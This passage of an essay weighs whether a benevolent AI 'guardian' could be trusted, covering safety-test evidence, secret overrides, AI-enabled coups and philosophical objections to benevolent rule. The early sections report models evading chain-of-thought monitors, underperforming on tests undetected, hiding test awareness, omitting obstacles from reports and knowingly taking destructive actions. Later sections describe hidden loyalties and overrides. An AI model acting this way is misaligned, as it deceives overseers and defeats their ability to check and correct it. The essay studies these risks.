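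A deployed AI can behave badly without having bad aims. OpenAI describes an agent that switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service, because it took the instruction to cover the alerts too. This is a small, real case of the misreading Goertzel feared in the AI Nanny, so people would need to check a guardian's understanding as well as its motives.

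Observation is limited because rare failures may take a long time to appear, monitors can miss them, and safeguards that block an action also hide what the AI would have done next. Developers therefore replay real work in a simulation, where they can give different models the same tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

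### Reading an AI's written reasoning

The number of flags depends on both the model and the monitor. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 90% of the cases, producing 90 flags. Astra could receive 45 flags because it misbehaves 50 times and the monitor still catches 90%, or because it misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches only 45%.

OpenAI's monitors read, among other things, the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This has been one of the best sources of evidence about a model's aims, because a model that plans to cheat has often written down the plan. The same safety overview says that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. It can deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers ask it to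 carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI described the change as a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% and Sol 16.1% on a measure of how well a model can control its own written reasoning.

OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade the monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol does. So the halving of flags may well reflect better conduct. But a model's written plan is useful evidence partly because the model isn't choosing its words for an inspector. Once a model can control what it writes, a clean record of its reasoning is weaker evidence of good aims, even if the model has never used this ability against anyone.

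The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, found that the model was better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising tests. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work.

The design of the models may make benevolence harder to verify. GPT-6 Astra uses a "looped" architecture, in which the network repeats some of its calculations and can do more thinking before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

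### Reading an AI's internal states

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings rather than relying on what it writes. A neural network represents information as patterns of numbers, and researchers try to work out which patterns correspond to which ideas. They can then check whether an idea is active when the model acts, and sometimes suppress the pattern to see what changes.

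A model's internal activity is the most promising evidence about its motives. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it knew these actions were transgressive as it took them. Someone who saw only the actions could not have told whether the model had made a mistake or knowingly done something wrong. The researchers also found cases where the model was aware of being tested but did not say so.

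Suppressing a model's internal representation of an idea helps to show whether that idea affects its behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's representation of being in a test, the model became more deceptive, and the increase was sharper than in any previous generation. The company called this moderately concerning and released the model. The result suggests that some of the model's honesty in tests depended on recognising them. But suppressing one representation may also disturb others, so the altered model may not behave as the original does when nobody is testing it.

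These methods could improve the odds in the earlier Bayes example, because a villain that never slips in its conduct might still fail an inspection of its internal states. But the inspectors have to know what to look for. An AI that regretted a forbidden action and one that did not care could both have the same active belief that the action was forbidden. To calibrate a lie detector, people need known lies and known truths. Researchers can create known bad examples by deliberately training flawed models, but they have no AI already known to be benevolent to use as a good example.

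### Repairing the faults that tests find

Developers also use tests to correct their models, and recent results are encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Anthropic had Claude act as a researcher and look for training methods that would fix ten common faults, including deception, flattery and obedience to harmful requests. Claude proposed methods, tested them and used the results to improve them. It found fixes for all ten faults without making the models less capable.

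For deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers' methods closed 20%. A hypothetical model that started at 60% would reach 94% with Claude's methods and 68% with the human researchers' methods.

Anthropic checked whether this result came only from training a model to pass one particular test. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen while developing them, and on Petri, a tool that puts models through long and hostile simulated conversations. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had used to develop them. This is evidence against the view that alignment work must fall behind as models improve, since better models can do more of the work.

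The evidence concerns faults that people have already identified and can measure. Claude could improve a deception score because someone had built a test for deception. There would be no such score for a fault that appeared only when an AI had the power to act on it. Using one AI to correct another also requires trusting the AI that makes the corrections.

### How much of this would apply to a guardian?

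Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a general case for the safety of the company's models. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Each claim makes up for some of the uncertainty in the others. If the tests missed a harmful goal, the model would probably lack the skill to hide a plot for long, and people could still contain it.

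A guardian would lose two of these protections by design. It would need great skill at finding and stopping hidden threats, which is close to the skill of hiding them, and it would be stronger than the safeguards around it. People would therefore have to rely almost entirely on the claim that it had no bad aims, the hardest of the three to establish. The report lists ways the company could be wrong even about present models. These models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, they may recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as they grow.

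The first claim is already weakening. Mythos 5.2 has stronger covert abilities than earlier models, though Anthropic thinks they are still too limited to undermine its argument. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but worries that a company that updates an old argument for each new model may dismiss every small change and keep the argument after it has stopped being true.

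OpenAI likewise warns that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Environments that seemed real to one model can look artificial to its successor, so testers have to keep making them more realistic. They can do this today because in many areas they still understand the tasks at least as well as the models do. The problem of how people could oversee an AI smarter than themselves is called "scalable oversight", and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats it as unsolved.

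Present tests can still help people reject a bad candidate. An AI that deceived its testers or ignored its limits would be unfit to be a guardian, and testers can now catch a good deal of this behaviour. They can also tell which of two models behaves better in ordinary work. But they are testing systems that people can still contain, retrain or switch off, so the results are weak evidence of what a much more capable AI would do once people could no longer do any of these things.

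## Who would build the guardian, and could they be trusted?

An AI can have exactly the aims its developers intended and still be dangerous, because those aims may be bad. Better methods of controlling AI do not solve this problem and could make it worse, since a would-be dictator needs an AI that reliably does what he wants. People who trust a guardian therefore also have to trust everyone who designs it, puts it in power or can alter it later.

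Any of these people could fail, which lowers the chance of getting a good guardian. Suppose the builders have a 90% chance of meaning well. If they do, they have a 90% chance of making the guardian they intended, and that guardian has a 90% chance of staying out of the wrong hands. The chance of getting a good guardian is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. That is below the 82% required in the earlier illustration if the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1%.

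### The secret override

One complaint Goertzel heard about the AI Nanny was that its builders might secretly program it to obey only them. He accepts that this is possible but gives two reasons why it might not happen.

He argues that the secret would endanger anyone who held it. If others suspected that an override existed, some would probably capture the developers and torture them until they gave up the password.

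That might frighten developers, but it would do little to keep them honest. The kidnappers would act on suspicion, and honest developers could not easily prove that there was no password, so they would be in about as much danger as dishonest ones. Dishonest developers could also order the Nanny to protect them once it took power. It would be little better if the kidnappers got the password, because the Nanny would then obey them.

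Goertzel's other arguments make the override more worrying. If he is right that the Nanny would have no reason to change its goals, a goal of obeying one person should last as long as a goal of ending disease. And even if power corrupts only humans, it could still corrupt the people with the password.

Goertzel's second reply is that an open, international and democratic community could develop the Nanny, which would make a secret override less likely. This is a much better answer, because people from rival countries would examine one another's work and have reason to expose any trick. One commenter on his article doubted that this would happen, arguing that elites already develop advanced technologies in secret and would do the same with AI.

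An open project also gives more people the opportunity to cheat. Suppose that each person with access has a 0.1% chance of trying to insert an override. In a closed team of ten, the chance that anybody tries is about 1%. In an open project with a thousand people, it is about 63%, so the project would have to catch about 99% of attempts to be as safe as a closed team that had no checks. But assuming the same 0.1% for both groups favours the closed team, whose members may have had a reason for shutting everyone else out. If each of them has a 5% chance of trying, the chance that somebody does is about 40%. Open development is probably still safer, provided that reviewers can recognise an override.

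Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding a hidden loyalty in the machine Goertzel imagined, since it would have an explicit list of goals and an extra one might stand out. In a neural network, loyalty to one person could be spread across billions of numbers that nobody could interpret, even if they were public. Tests might miss it too, because the AI could behave perfectly until that person gave the order.

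The danger would continue after launch if anyone could still change the guardian's software. People who can correct its mistakes can also corrupt it, and someone else could steal their access. The Nanny's inhibition against changing its goals largely avoids this danger, but it would also protect any override the builders had built in.

### Who would put it in power?

Goertzel describes two ways the Nanny could be installed and finds both conceivable. One party could install it "without asking everybody else's permission", or the most powerful governments could agree to it.

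A party that seized power this way would be acting without anyone else's consent. It might plead an emergency, like a passer-by who breaks down the door of a burning house without waiting for the owner, but in that case the neighbours can see the fire and the passer-by leaves afterwards. A country that installed a guardian because it had secretly discovered a terrible danger would be asking everyone to take its word and live with the result for up to 200 years.

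An attempt to seize power could also start the kind of war that a guardian ought to prevent, because a government that expected a rival to take permanent control might attack first. Another reader commenting on Goertzel's article predicted that several AIs of about human ability would appear at around the same time, that some would be warlike, and that the Nanny would not necessarily be the strongest.

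An agreement among the most powerful governments would be less likely to start a war, but it would leave out most countries. Governments can also agree to something their people do not want, and some powerful governments do not let their citizens vote them out. The governments would also bargain for advantages. When the victors of the Second World War founded the United Nations, five countries kept permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto. The founders of a guardian might similarly exempt their own weapons laboratories from its inspections. A worldwide vote would come closer to consent, but even if 80% of people voted in favour, more than 1.5 billion would be living under a ruler they had rejected and, unlike losing voters in a democracy, could not try to vote out at the next election.

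Goertzel's hope that a shared danger will make governments cooperate has some precedent. The futurist David Wood recounts on his blog how warnings in the 1980s that a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter" helped to change the attitudes of American and Soviet leaders. But governments would find it much easier to agree to restrain a weapon than to give up control of the world.

Straus (2025), in *AI will create a World Government*, is more pessimistic about governments. He notes that people have campaigned for a free, federal world government for more than a century without getting one. He expects an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, to set up a world government to stabilize the world and secure its own position. It would probably also stop any competing AGI from emerging. Straus compares relying on this to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate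 long throw in American football.

In this third scenario, the builders might lose control along with everyone else. Straus thinks an AGI would rewrite itself, and that the preferences its makers programmed in would almost certainly not survive in their original form. The rewriting might remove a secret override, but it might also remove any protections for the public. He would therefore rather give people ways to talk to the AGI and persuade it.

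Straus also discusses a proposal by Tony Czarnecki for a council of "uplifted" humans, whose technological enhancements would make them quick and clever enough for an AGI to respect their votes. Czarnecki presents this as democracy, but Straus calls it an aristocracy, though he thinks it might be the best protection available to people who refused enhancement. People would also have to trust whoever controlled the supply of enhancements, since they would have a great deal of influence over who sat on the council.

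### The Oligarch Control Problem

Wood named the danger from AI's owners in *The Oligarch Control Problem* (dw2, December 2025), a set of bullet points. He argues that the few people who will control systems close to AGI could cause a catastrophe, and that this risk deserves as much attention as controlling the AI itself.

Wood expects that once AGI can do almost every job better than people can, most people will have no economic value and will depend on the owners of the AGI. There would be enough for everyone, and the owners might be willing to share it. But each owner would have reason to fear being attacked or overthrown by another, especially if the next advance could give one a brief advantage. The owners would then put their own safety ahead of other people's needs, and might strike first. Wood stresses that they needn't be particularly bad people for this to happen.

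Wood makes the same argument about superintelligent AIs, which might also fear one another. He rejects the hope that either the owners or the AIs will keep one another in check. He also doesn't assume that owners who behaved well "on the way up" will keep doing so once they are nearly all-powerful. He wants people to act while they still have some influence.

These are bullet points rather than a finished argument. They mostly assume that control of AGI will stay in a few hands, which might not happen if cheap copies spread quickly. A guardian would remove this uncertainty in the worst way, because a single system would have power over the whole world. Its owners would have no rivals, whereas the several oligarchs Wood imagines might obstruct one another.

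*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. The paper describes three ways that AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. The heads of AI projects could build secret loyalties into systems that other people then use. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than humans at skills such as planning, persuasion and hacking.

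The AI Nanny would plan better than humans, and its robots would already do the work of soldiers and police. A secret override would make it obey whoever controlled the override. Those people would hardly need a coup, since everyone else would have handed over power voluntarily.

The rewards for controlling such a system could be enormous. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) cites a 2019 interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had devised a cap on investors' profits because the company could "maybe capture the light cone of all future value in the ...", the light cone being everything that people could ever reach or affect. Altman was talking about money, and the cap shows that he had at least thought about how to divide it, but it does not settle who would give the AI its orders.

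### Criticism from the left

Another commenter on Goertzel's article objected that "dreams of superhuman patriarchs legitimate the existing structures of oppression." If this is right, the idea of a guardian can do harm even if nobody builds one. People who believe that only a wise, all-powerful ruler can keep them safe may more readily accept the less wise rulers they already have.

Marginal Revolution's *Critique of transhumanism* (2010) quotes a critic who argues that the case for rule by benign superintelligent beings, who know people's interests better than people do, repeats arguments for totalitarianism from the French Revolution to Marxism-Leninism. Goertzel could answer that those regimes had human rulers, whereas an AI need not share human ambitions. But the AI's builders might have such ambitions, and revolutionaries also said they needed unchecked power only for a while.

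In "The Anti-Democratizing Politics of Superlativity", a 2008 post on his blog Amor Mundi, Carrico lists ways in which extreme hopes and fears about technology can undermine democracy. He argues that talk of existential risk offers an excuse to bypass democracy, and that apocalyptic imagery frightens people in a way that authoritarians have long found useful. Futurists who dismiss the majority as ignorant or irrational then insist, sometimes while appearing "oh so reluctant", that experts must decide. Carrico says he does not deny that climate change and the spread of weapons are real dangers.

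A commenter replied that people could misuse any warning in this way, including those about global warming, and reasonably asked for cases of transhumanists who wanted to bypass democracy. Three years later, Goertzel's article came close to providing one. He reluctantly proposed a guardian and said it was conceivable that one party would install it without permission, but he did not recommend that route and suggested democratic development as a safeguard.

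Carrico admits that the groups he criticises are marginal. In Amor Mundi (2007), he says he pays attention to them because they favour technocratic elites over democratic deliberation, and technical fixes over dealing with social problems such as unsustainable industry. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), he quotes C. S. Lewis's warning: "What we call Man's power is, in reality, a power possessed by some men". Goertzel asks whether humanity needs an AI Nanny, but particular people would build it, and they would have their own interests.

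Carrico also thought that faster computer chips were no more likely to produce a superintelligent AI soon than a growing pile of abacuses. Progress in AI since 2013 has made this look much too dismissive, and has made his question about who would hold the power more urgent.

Abbott (2012), in *Transhumanism's Dark Side*, considers whether people who want to create "AI gods" are likely to be kind. He is responding to the transhumanist Giulio Prisco, who was confident that such people would not start a war over AI, because education and civilization are gradually making humanity gentler. Prisco's evidence included our growing kindness to animals. Abbott answers that people today run the largest meat industry in history, and that most of them pay someone else to do the slaughtering. Abbott does not discuss a guardian, but his example suggests that its builders might be kind to everyone they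 met and still accept terrible suffering that they did not have to see.

Abbott is also uneasy about "a bunch of rich people" who worship progress. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Thomas argues that such people now have real political power. He writes about "up-wing" politics, a term from a 1973 manifesto by the futurist FM-2030, who wanted technology to free people from every human limitation. Thomas thinks supporters of up-wing politics hope to escape political disagreements by creating more intelligence. Because they blame the world's problems on human biology rather than injustice, they may conclude that ordinary people are too stupid to decide the future. Thomas connects this outlook with Silicon Valley billionaires such as Peter Thiel, who does not believe that freedom and democracy are compatible.

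Thomas puts people who fear that superintelligence will destroy humanity under the same label as people who think it is no threat at all. An argument for a guardian also isn't wrong just because unpleasant people might like it. But anyone asking who would build the guardian has good reason to look at who has the money and ambition to do it. A builder who thinks that most people are stupid can also easily use that belief to excuse not asking their permission.

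Some transhumanist anarchists object for other reasons. Gillis (2020), in *Anarchy and Transhumanism*, criticises an approach that fixes human values in their present form and "enslaves non-human minds" to serve them. On this view, the guardian could be a victim of its builders. Human Iterations' *Transhumanism Implies Anarchism* (2017) argues that people need not wait for AI, because most of the planet's computing power is in the minds of people in slums and shantytowns. Freeing and connecting those minds would be well worth doing with or without a guardian, but it would not stop a small group from making a plague and might even give more people the knowledge to make one.

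### Would people be freer without a guardian?

The critics have to consider who would benefit if nobody restrained AI. Goertzel defends the Nanny by comparing it with government, and he suspects that without governments "gangs of armed thugs" would impose something even worse. Likewise, without a guardian, the strongest companies, armies and criminals could use AI however they liked.

Thomas, one of Silicon Valley's harshest critics, supports part of this reply, since he also thinks that leaving AI alone would suit the powerful. He describes the effective accelerationist movement, whose supporters demand in their manifesto that people develop AGI as fast as possible, with no oversight or regulation. He thinks they deny the dangers mainly because they dislike government intervention, and that their ideas serve the interests of wealthy elites.

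This is a good argument for restraining the people who build AI. But a guardian is only one way to do that, and its own builders would be among those who most need restraining. An ordinary regulator can also be corrupt, but journalists can expose it and a later government can replace it.

Goertzel has since put more emphasis on sharing control. In a foreword that Wood quotes on dw2, he warns that AGI could "entrench authoritarianism" and calls worldwide participation in governing it a "pragmatic necessity". Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* presents him as a supporter of "decentralized acceleration". Spreading AI widely would make it harder for a few owners to dominate others. But it is in tension with Goertzel's case for the Nanny, which began with the fear that technology would give too many people too much destructive power.

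Wood would rather pause the development of any AI that might lead to self-improving AGI until people can be highly confident that the result will be beneficial. He guesses that such a pause has about a two in three chance of happening. Some people who responded to him online put it at 1% or called it impossible. Wood points out that the American and Chinese governments have already made powerful companies obey them, and that smaller laboratories would struggle to get enough computing power to reach AGI first. If he is right, governments could restrain the builders without installing a guardian. They would gain a lot of power over AI companies, but voters, courts and other governments would still have some ways to resist them if they abused it.

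## Would a good guardian still wrong the people it protects?

Several philosophers hold that a ruler can wrong people through its position over them, however well it treats them. They would object to a guardian even if all the doubts about its motives, skill and builders were groundless, and everybody knew that it prevented plagues and wars and never abused its power. Most of their arguments are older than computers and concern kings, fathers and civil servants.

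### The kindly master

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. A person is free if she could go through any of them, including those she doesn't want to enter. Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he likes. If he leaves them all open, she can go where she pleases, but only because he lets her. Pettit traces the idea to the Roman republicans, who thought a slave with a kindly master was still unfree.

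Pettit calls the slave's condition domination, meaning subjection to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the other uses it. In an example from Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that resembles the guardian's case, a local council hires lifesavers to watch a beach. If the lifesavers had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate the swimmers, even though they were there to save lives.

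Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for living well in a particular society, such as speaking one's mind or changing jobs. A guardian that could only stop people from enriching uranium would hardly affect these liberties. Goertzel's AI Nanny could interfere with nearly all of them, because it would be connected to homes, cars and robots everywhere.

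A person in someone else's power may worry that he will use it badly, but she will worry less as he proves more trustworthy. Pettit argues that she also has reason to object to being in his power at all, however unlikely he is to use it. If everyone knows that a guardian is good, only the second objection remains.

It is hard to say how serious the complaint is. The example of the slave exaggerates it, because slavery was wrong in many other ways. Even kindly masters owned people, lived off their work and could sell their children. A closer comparison is Pettit's example of an employee whose boss could fire her for her political opinions but lets her speak freely. She has a real grievance, and a good law would take that power away from him, but few people would run a serious risk of catastrophe to do it.

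The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit answers in the 2026 paper, thinks that the real evil in slavery and caste is inferiority to another human being. On his view, ranking a person below a collective body is "a kind of category mistake", but people can still be inferior to the officials of a state, because those officials are other people. Kolodny's argument isn't about AI, but it suggests that a guardian nobody controlled might be less insulting than a king, since no human being would be ruling through it, though this would be little comfort to someone it had locked up.

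Kolodny also objects that Pettit's standard makes domination inescapable, because a person's neighbours could always band together against her. Pettit answers that a gang that might form is not yet an agent with power over anyone. By this reasoning, the possibility that someone might build a guardian does not put people under its power today, but they would be under its power as soon as it took control.

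Pettit's theory also supplies the best reply on the guardian's behalf. Anyone with a homemade plague has power over everybody else, and republicans have always wanted a state strong enough to protect people from private masters. But they also want citizens to share control of that state on equal terms. Pettit says that someone who dislikes a decision can then regard it as "tough luck" rather than the work of a will hostile or indifferent to her. A scientist whose laboratory a good guardian had closed would also know that it meant her no harm, but she would have had no share in controlling it, so on Pettit's view she would still have a complaint.

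### Governing people like children

In *On the common saying* (1793), Immanuel Kant called a government that treats its subjects as a kind father treats his children "the greatest conceivable despotism", because they would have to wait passively for the ruler to decide how they ought to be happy. People disagree about what happiness is, so he thought laws should leave each person to seek it in his own way, as long as he respects the same freedom in others.

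Kant objected to paternal government but made an exception for measures that keep the state in existence, such as import restrictions a country needs to stay strong enough to resist its enemies. Preventing an engineered plague would surely qualify, so his objection applies to a guardian's additional duties more than to its main one. The AI Nanny's mandate to help abolish disease and scarcity is paternalistic if people can't refuse the help, but otherwise harmless.

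Kant also calls a government despotic if the same person makes the laws and carries them out, according to *Despotism*, an entry in the Kant Lexicon. The Nanny seems to fit this definition, because it would decide which technologies to forbid and then send robots to enforce the bans.

The critics can't easily cite Kant on removing a ruler, because he thought subjects must never rebel, even against a tyrant. He argued that someone would have to judge between them and the ruler, and someone else would then have to stand above that judge. But he insisted that subjects be free to publish their criticisms, since a ruler who could never be mistaken would be "more than a human being". He also denied that a people could bind its descendants to a fixed religious creed, because later generations must be able to correct its errors. That seems to rule out an arrangement that nobody could correct for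 200 years.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, never merely for his own good. This allows a guardian to stop a terrorist, but Mill was wary of preventing crimes before anyone commits them, because almost any freedom could help somebody commit one. He thought a government could ban poison if people used it only for murder, but it also has innocent and useful purposes. He proposed that sellers record each buyer's name and reason for buying, which would deter poisoners without stopping anyone else. Recording orders for synthetic DNA would follow the same principle. Such records would not be enough against a weapon that could kill millions before anyone checked them, and Mill's principle would then permit stricter measures.

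In *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville feared a form of oppression that causes little pain. He expected the rulers of democratic nations to be guardians rather than tyrants. He imagined an "immense and tutelary power" that provides for people's security, supplies their needs and manages their main concerns. Unlike a parent who prepares children for adulthood, it keeps people in "perpetual childhood". It rarely forces anyone to act, but it regulates their lives with small rules until they lose the habit of deciding for themselves.

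Tocqueville's argument counts much more against some guardians than others. He thought that having to obey on a few important occasions does less damage than being controlled in everyday matters, which wears down a person's will. By that standard, Yudkowsky's Sysop, which would refuse an occasional request and otherwise keep out of the way, might be less degrading than a meddlesome bureaucracy. The AI Nanny would be more dangerous because it would run the houses and factories and could easily take over all the small decisions too, which people might be grateful for.

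### Experts and rulers

Most people would not try to fly an airliner, and supporters of rule by experts, from Plato onwards, have asked why governing should be different. The political scientist Robert Dahl examined their case in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), when a few officials and specialists were making decisions that could kill hundreds of millions of people. He defined guardians as a minority who have the moral knowledge to understand the public good, know how to achieve it, and are willing to pursue it. Dahl thought leaving decisions to such a minority conflicted with the equality of citizens, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy itself*.

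In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl argued that the comparison between guardians and skilled experts fails. A patient asks a doctor what an operation would do and then decides whether to have it. A democracy can likewise delegate work to experts while keeping the final decision, but guardianship takes that decision away. Political decisions also usually require people to choose between good things, and technical knowledge can't settle how much of one is worth giving up for another.

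Suppose a line of research has a 1% chance of causing a plague that would kill a million people, but is certain to lead to a cure that would save 8,000 patients. Banning it would save 10,000 lives on average and lose 8,000. Two people who accept these numbers could still disagree about the ban. One who wants the fewest expected deaths would ban the research. The other might allow it because they think society owes more to patients who are already ill than to people who will probably never be in danger.

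Dahl was writing about human rulers, and two of his points are weaker against a machine. Experts usually know one subject well, but a superintelligence might know them all. Dahl also doubted that guardians would stay virtuous once they had power, but Goertzel argues that an AI with fixed goals has no reason to become greedy. As for moral knowledge, an AI might understand ethics better than anyone, or it might follow people's own deeper wishes, as coherent extrapolated volition is meant to ensure.

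But a guardian whose values never changed would also keep any errors in them. In the 1793 essay, Kant denied the vote to women, servants and day labourers. He also excluded barbers, though not wig-makers, because a wig-maker sells a product and a barber only his labour. He admitted that the line was hard to draw. If someone had built a guardian that year to last 200 years, and given it the best moral philosophy available, it would have enforced these exclusions until 1993. A good guardian would have to be able to learn, and people would have to hope that it was learning the right things.

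Mill had a further objection, which would apply even if the guardian made every decision correctly. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagined a good despot of "superhuman mental activity" who managed all the affairs of a passive people, and asked what sort of human beings they would become. He thought people develop their abilities by using them, and have little reason to think hard about public questions if their thoughts make no difference. A defender can reply that most citizens spend little time on politics now. A guardian that only policed dangerous technology could also leave them to run their own towns, schools and courts, which might give them more practice than an occasional national election.

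### Decisions that nobody can follow

The philosopher John Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for government in which algorithms make or shape public decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he asks whether such decisions can be legitimate, leaving aside worries about privacy. He thinks a legitimate process should let people take part and understand the reasons for decisions that affect them. If algorithms make better decisions for reasons that nobody can follow, there will be steady pressure to let them take over, leaving humans with less and less to do.

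Danaher builds on David Estlund, who argued that experts do not gain the right to rule merely by knowing best. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The same objection applies when the expert is a machine.

Danaher considers two responses. People could resist by insisting on human decisions, but they would give up the benefits of better decisions by algorithms. Or they could accommodate the algorithms, for example by enhancing human minds or working in partnership with machines, but he doubts that this would preserve enough understanding. His conclusion is pessimistic, though he was writing about the systems governments were then adopting rather than about a guardian.

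The best answer is that people accept many decisions they don't understand. Few passengers could explain why air traffic control has delayed their landing, and few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates. They accept these decisions because each covers a narrow subject and because somebody can demand an explanation. Someone who judges a government only by its results wouldn't mind if nobody could demand one. But a person the guardian has imprisoned seems to deserve more than an assurance that the decision was correct. Kant thought that people must be able to convince themselves by reason that the force used on them is lawful, and they couldn't do this if the guardian had to keep its reasons secret.

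### Who decides that humanity has grown up?

Goertzel's comparison with a nanny is partly an answer to the charge of paternalism. Treating children like children isn't wrong, and a nanny leaves when they grow up. Tocqueville makes the same distinction between a parent and the tutelary power he describes. The comparison would justify the AI Nanny only if humanity were like a child in the relevant ways.

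A nanny knows what adulthood is like because she has grown up herself, but nobody has seen a grown-up humanity. A child who puts up with a nanny also grows up in about 18 years and then enjoys being an adult. The AI Nanny's term would last 200 years, or about eight generations, so most of the people under it would spend their whole lives in its care.

In Goertzel's proposal, the guardian's term ends on a fixed date. Nobody can move the date, but people may not be ready when it arrives. If the guardian decided instead, people would need its permission to do without it. That has gone badly among humans. Mill, who worked for the East India Company, excluded children and societies he considered backward from his principle of liberty. He thought despotism over those societies was legitimate if it aimed at their improvement. In 1919 the League of Nations put former colonies under the tutelage of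 "advanced" countries because their peoples were "not yet able to stand by themselves". South Africa received South West Africa on these terms in 1920, and the territory became independent, as Namibia, only in 1990. A benevolent guardian would not want to exploit its wards, but it would still have to choose a standard of maturity, and the wards might reasonably have a different one.

The people could vote on whether to keep the guardian. In *A response to the question What is Enlightenment*, published in 1784, Kant warned that a public whose guardians have kept it under a yoke may come to insist on staying there. He thought that people outgrow this slowly and need freedom to do so. If he is right, people might vote to keep the guardian only because it had trained them to. But if they voted to leave and the guardian ignored them because it judged them immature, they would never get the freedom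 they need to mature. The least bad rule may be to give them what they vote for and accept that they might be wrong, as societies do when they let 18-year-olds make their own decisions.

Even this would not fit the AI Nanny, which has to hand over to another AI. A family that replaced its nanny with a cleverer one when the children turned 18 would hardly be treating them as adults, even if they had helped to choose the new nanny.

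Goertzel's other comparison, with government, is better because it treats people as adults who sometimes endanger one another. It also fits Pettit's view that only a state can protect people from private domination.

However, needing some government doesn't justify every kind. Pettit argues that a state does not dominate people merely because they cannot escape states altogether, since the worldwide system of states arose unintentionally from many separate actions and nobody keeps it going. A guardian would be different, because its builders would have made it inescapable on purpose. People can also sometimes leave a bad government for a better one. Kant preferred a world of separate states, despite the danger of war, to a single power that had absorbed the others.

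### Life in the Culture

The novelist Iain M. Banks spent much of his career describing a managed future that most readers would like to live in. His Culture is a galaxy-wide civilization in which superintelligent machines called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds. Nobody has to work, and there is no money. People live for centuries, change sex when they like and produce drugs in their own glands. Because Banks stipulates that the Minds are mostly benevolent, the novels are no evidence that real ones would be, but they are a good test of whether anything is wrong with a guardian if we assume it is good.

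The Culture largely escapes the charge of paternalism. Its citizens may risk their lives for fun, and some refuse to keep the backup copies of their minds that would save them. They also vote. When the Culture went to war with the Idirans, a religious empire, the citizens who had opposed the war split off to form their own society. Being able to leave protects them, and people on a single planet under a single guardian would not have that protection.

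The Culture's citizens have much less control over what the Minds do in secret. Special Circumstances, the Culture's intelligence service, interferes in other civilizations to improve them. In *The Player of Games* (1988), it sends Gurgeh, a champion games player, to compete in a cruel empire where success in a game determines who rules. A drone has blackmailed him into going, and he learns only afterwards that the Minds were using him to bring down the empire. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds conspires to provoke a war with a sadistic species without asking the citizens in whose name it will be fought. The Minds have good reasons in both cases, and the empire's victims are better off. But Gurgeh thought he was choosing to play a game, and on Pettit's account misrepresenting someone's options is a form of interference.

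The novels have powerful admirers. Boucher and McAvan report in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* that Elon Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described, and that Jeff Bezos named Banks "a huge personal favourite". Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, considers the series the best picture of life after AGI. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, calls the Culture's values "a winning strategy". They seem to take from the books mainly the idea that humans could live happily alongside far more intelligent machines.

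Boucher and McAvan are more suspicious, arguing that the novels make government by superintelligent systems seem normal, as if politics were over, and that Special Circumstances offers an excuse for doing evil in a good cause. They think this appeals to executives who expect to cause great disruption on the way to abundance. Banks was a socialist who hated the super-rich, and the novels often dwell on the moral damage done by the Culture's interventions, so his readers may be partly at fault. The critics who see the Culture as balanced between utopia and dystopia probably read the books most accurately.

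### Would there be anything left to do?

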